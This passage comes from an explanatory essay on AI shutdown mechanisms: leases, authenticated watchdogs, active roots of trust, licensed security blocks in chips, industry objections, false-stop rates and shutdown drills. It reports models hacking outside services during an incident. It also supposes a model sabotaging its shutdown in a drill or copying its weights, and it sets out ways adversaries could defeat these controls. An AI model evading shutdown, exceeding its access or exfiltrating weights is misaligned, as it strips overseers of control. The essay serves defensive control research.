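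If a lease lasts *L* seconds, a machine can run for up to *L* seconds after the permission service starts refusing renewals. If the machine renews its lease every *R* seconds, it can keep working for at least *L* − *R* seconds after the network fails. With a five-minute lease renewed every minute, a compromised system could run for five minutes after the refusal, and a network fault of less than four minutes would not interrupt any machine. A 90-second lease renewed at the same interval would stop the compromised system within 90 seconds, but a 30-second network fault could then stop healthy machines.

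A lease also needs a reliable clock, because an adversary who controls the hypervisor could supply a false time so that the lease never seems to expire. A timer outside the server avoids this problem.

### Watchdog timers

Many small computers have a *watchdog timer*, a countdown that restarts the computer if its software stops responding. Working software keeps resetting the countdown, but malware can do that too. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) proposes an *authenticated* watchdog timer, which software can reset only with a signed ticket from a remote server called the hub.

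By "dominance" they mean that the hub can choose any code and force a device to run it within a fixed time. Attestation only tells the hub what the device is running. Their system, CIDER, works like this:

1. After every reset, a small start-up program checks that the hub has approved the device's main software. If it hasn't, the start-up program installs an approved version.
2. The start-up program locks its own code against changes and starts the timer. Only a reset can undo either step.
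3. The main software gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the hub with an attestation report.
4. If the hub accepts the report, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of seconds. The timer checks the ticket and extends its countdown by that much.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device, and the process starts again.

Each ticket is a lease, valid only for a limited time. The timer holds the hub's public key but no secrets, so key-extraction attacks like those used against TEEs would gain an adversary nothing. The start-up program never runs at the same time as the software it checks, which removes most opportunities for interference.

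Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards that cost between $15 and $240, including a Raspberry Pi module. The separate timer used a processor that costs less than $3. Fetching a ticket every minute slowed the boards by 0.28 to 0.64 per cent on average. When the hub rejected a board's software, the board took 16 to 30 seconds to install a very small update and restart. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* describes a follow-up, Lazarus, which puts the timer in ARM TrustZone, a protected part of the main processor. Lazarus therefore needs no separate timer chip, but it relies on the main processor to keep the timer isolated.

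CIDER assumes that the hub is secure, that attackers have no physical access, and that nobody can block the network indefinitely. It also needs every device that could interfere with the main processor to reset along with it. This is difficult on an AI server, where those devices include the accelerators, the network cards and the baseboard management controller. A timer that reset only the main processor could leave altered firmware running on them, so cutting power to the whole server would be safer.

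A system that loses contact with the hub doesn't have to stop completely. Xu and colleagues suggest a "safe mode", in which a lift, for example, keeps carrying passengers with its network connection off. An AI server could similarly save its work and keep the model in memory, without letting it use tools or the network.

### Active roots of trust

A watchdog acts only when its timer expires. To stop a machine sooner, the operator has to send a command, which malware on the machine can discard. For this reason, Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik (2021), in *GAROTA*, describe most roots of trust for small devices as passive, meaning that they can prove a device carried out an action but can't make it do so. GAROTA is an *active* root of trust, which guarantees that trusted code will run when a chosen event occurs.

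It relies on interrupts, the hardware signals that make a processor leave its current task and run a particular piece of code. Added circuitry resets the processor if other software tries to change or interrupt the trusted code, or to alter the interrupt settings. The trusted code always runs first after a reset, so malware that interferes with it only causes it to run again.

Aliaj and colleagues built three examples. One sounds an alarm when a sensor gets too hot, another runs a task at regular intervals, and the third resets the device on command from the network. Every incoming message in the third example triggers the trusted code, which resets the device if the message starts with the letter "r". The demonstration didn't check who sent the message, though the researchers say a real system should.

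The tested version of GAROTA used an openMSP430, a simple open-source processor, implemented on a reprogrammable chip. GAROTA increased the processor's logic by 2.3 per cent and its registers by 4.8 per cent, and did not slow its programs. Formal verification covered the added circuitry, but not the trusted code, which each user has to supply.

GAROTA is for single-core processors that run at up to about 16 MHz with 64 KB of memory, so it can't simply be added to an AI server. It would suit a small controller that cuts the server's power. That controller should respond to a timer as well as network commands, because GAROTA can't react to a command that never arrives.

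### Off-switches inside AI chips

A thief, or an owner who wants to evade control, could disconnect a server's external timer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of copies of the check inside the AI chip itself. Each copy, called a *security block*, is a small circuit that also does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data. The block does this job only while its allowance is above zero. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits.

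To request more operations, the chip's licensing block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. Because the block counts operations, nobody can extend a licence by slowing a clock, although an idle chip would keep its unused allowance until someone switched it off.

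An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project, funded with about $1 billion, to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

However, the blocks would not be fully independent. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, and Valsorda suspects that the weakness disclosed in December 2026 is in this family. If an attacker could work out the authoriser's private key, every block that relied on it would accept forged licences, and nobody could replace the public key if it was built into the circuitry.

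Petrie anticipates failures like this and recommends mixing several designs on each chip. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block selects at random. After seeing 100 licences, an attacker would know at most half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge another licence. At one guess a second, that would take about a year.

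Nobody has built a chip with these blocks. Designing and manufacturing one would take years, and chips without the blocks would remain in use for even longer. A leading chip maker would have to cooperate, and outsiders would need to examine the chip's design, manufacturing and key handling before they could trust it. A fault in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance, privacy and cost among the open problems for such controls, and argue that the long lead times are a reason to start research before anyone needs the result.

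Even a finished version of the embedded design would be a poor way to stop one misbehaving agent. A licence would apply to the chip rather than to a particular AI system, and Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that chips can keep working through a network failure. By comparison, OpenAI's Control Room takes up to 35 seconds. The embedded design makes more sense for chips that a company or government no longer controls.

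### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, whose cooperation would matter most, opposes building kill switches into chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* links the company's position to the Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025 that would require location tracking and allow for remote kill switches. Chinese officials, meanwhile, alleged that the chips already contained back doors.

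NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption project with a built-in government backdoor. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence.

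Petrie's design would avoid a single point of failure on the chip, but not in the authoriser's keys. Anyone who stole those keys could license every chip that accepted them, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. These measures reduce the risk that concerns NVIDIA, but don't remove it.

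The Clipper comparison is less convincing. Clipper gave the government a way to decrypt people's communications, whereas a licence check doesn't need to read anyone's data. The danger to scanners and radar would also be smaller if the rules applied only to high-end AI chips for data centres. O'Gara and colleagues say these made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

Much of the disagreement is about who controls the switch. NVIDIA objects to hardware that lets someone other than the user disable the chip, but it accepts optional software that the user controls. That seems to cover an AI company that issues leases to its own servers.

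NVIDIA has since agreed to more monitoring of chips after it sells them, CBS News reported in November 2026 in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. According to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026), cloud operators outside the United States must run NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence verification tool, and the company will also send inspectors.

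Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him they could implement its tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and an industry association that includes NVIDIA had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Tracking a chip doesn't disable it, so NVIDIA hasn't conceded that disabling chips is feasible. But if NVIDIA can make customers run a location check, it could presumably make them run a licence check too.

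In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when its use would be justified. Leases make these questions more pressing because whoever renews them can stop a system by not renewing them. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would at least let a company ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, though the company would have to obey it in the meantime.

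### Needless stops

A system that stops whenever the evidence fails will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong. With one false failure per million checks, 1,000 machines that report every minute (1.44 million checks a day) would cause about 1.4 needless stops a day. A training job spread across all the machines might halt whenever one of them stops. If each halt set the job back half an hour, it would lose about 43 minutes a day.

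The operator could instead wait for three failures in a row. If failures were independent, the chance of three together would be one in 10¹⁸, and a needless stop would happen about once in two billion years. In the earlier example with reports every 60 seconds, the extra two minutes of waiting would raise the longest time a detectable change could last from 97 seconds to 217.

Real faults often aren't independent. An expired certificate, for instance, causes every check to fail until someone replaces it. Let *N* be the number of checks a day, *p* the chance that a fault begins at any one check, and *f* the share of faults that last for at least three checks. Then:

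needless stops per day ≈ *N* × *p* × *f*

If one fault in ten lasts that long, the expected number of stops is 1,440,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.144 a day, or about one a week. This is a useful improvement, but far short of one stop every two billion years.

Waiting helps even less when machines share a fault. Suppose the release team updates the stop program everywhere but forgets to add the new hash to the reference values. All 1,000 machines then fail every check, so the three-failure rule only delays the mass stop by two minutes. The team can avoid this by adding the hash first and then updating a few machines before the rest.

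Two people should have to approve any suspension of enforcement, and each suspension should expire on its own. When many machines fail at once, the cause is probably a mistake, but if enforcement were suspended automatically, an adversary could disable it by making enough machines fail.

The response can also depend on the kind of failure. A valid report with the wrong measurement is good evidence that the code has changed, so the operator has little reason to wait for two more. A missing report is more likely to result from a network fault, although an adversary can also block reports. After the first missing report, the operator could cut the machine's access to outside networks and give it no new work, then stop it after the third. An agent couldn't use the extra two minutes to copy the model's weights elsewhere, and a false alarm would do little harm. The House bill would direct the secretary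 to consider requiring graduated responses, from slowing a system to shutting it down.

### Drills and deliberate faults

OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, and a live drill might have revealed the problem beforehand. In a live drill, the operator stops a real job without warning the people or agents working on it. The operator then checks the model's output, the programs it started and the machine's power use, and waits long enough to see whether the scheduler restarts the job.

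Deliberate-fault tests check what happens when part of the shutdown path breaks. The operator might send the verifier a report with a wrong hash, disconnect the permission service or withhold a watchdog's ticket. The AI system should then stop without anyone sending a command. These tests are especially important for leases because a bug that renews them forever would go unnoticed in normal use.

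A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 30 successes in a row rule out failure rates above about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 successes in a row, or 25 years of monthly drills. Operators should therefore automate small, frequent drills.

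The calculation also holds only if an emergency resembles the drills. Small drills can't show what happens when a whole cluster has to stop at once, and OpenAI's two-week pause in some training after the July incident is weak evidence of how well an automatic shutdown of that size would work.

The House bill wouldn't require companies to practise shutting down their systems, and it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents they must report. If a model sabotaged its shutdown during a drill, the government might never hear about it, even though it would be an excellent early warning. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

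### Copies running elsewhere

A drill can stop everything on the operator's own machines and still miss a program running elsewhere. In the July incident, OpenAI's models hacked four services besides Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anything an agent had left running there could have continued after OpenAI shut down its own cluster. To stop such programs, the operator has to revoke every password and key the agent obtained and ask the owners of the other systems to remove whatever it left behind.

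An unencrypted copy of the model is harder to deal with, because it can run on a machine that never requests a lease. Security blocks could make a chip require a licence wherever it is, but they wouldn't affect chips already in use.

The House bill treats an AI system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, even if the system hasn't copied them. That is a sensible point to raise the alarm, because the operator may still be able to reach every copy.
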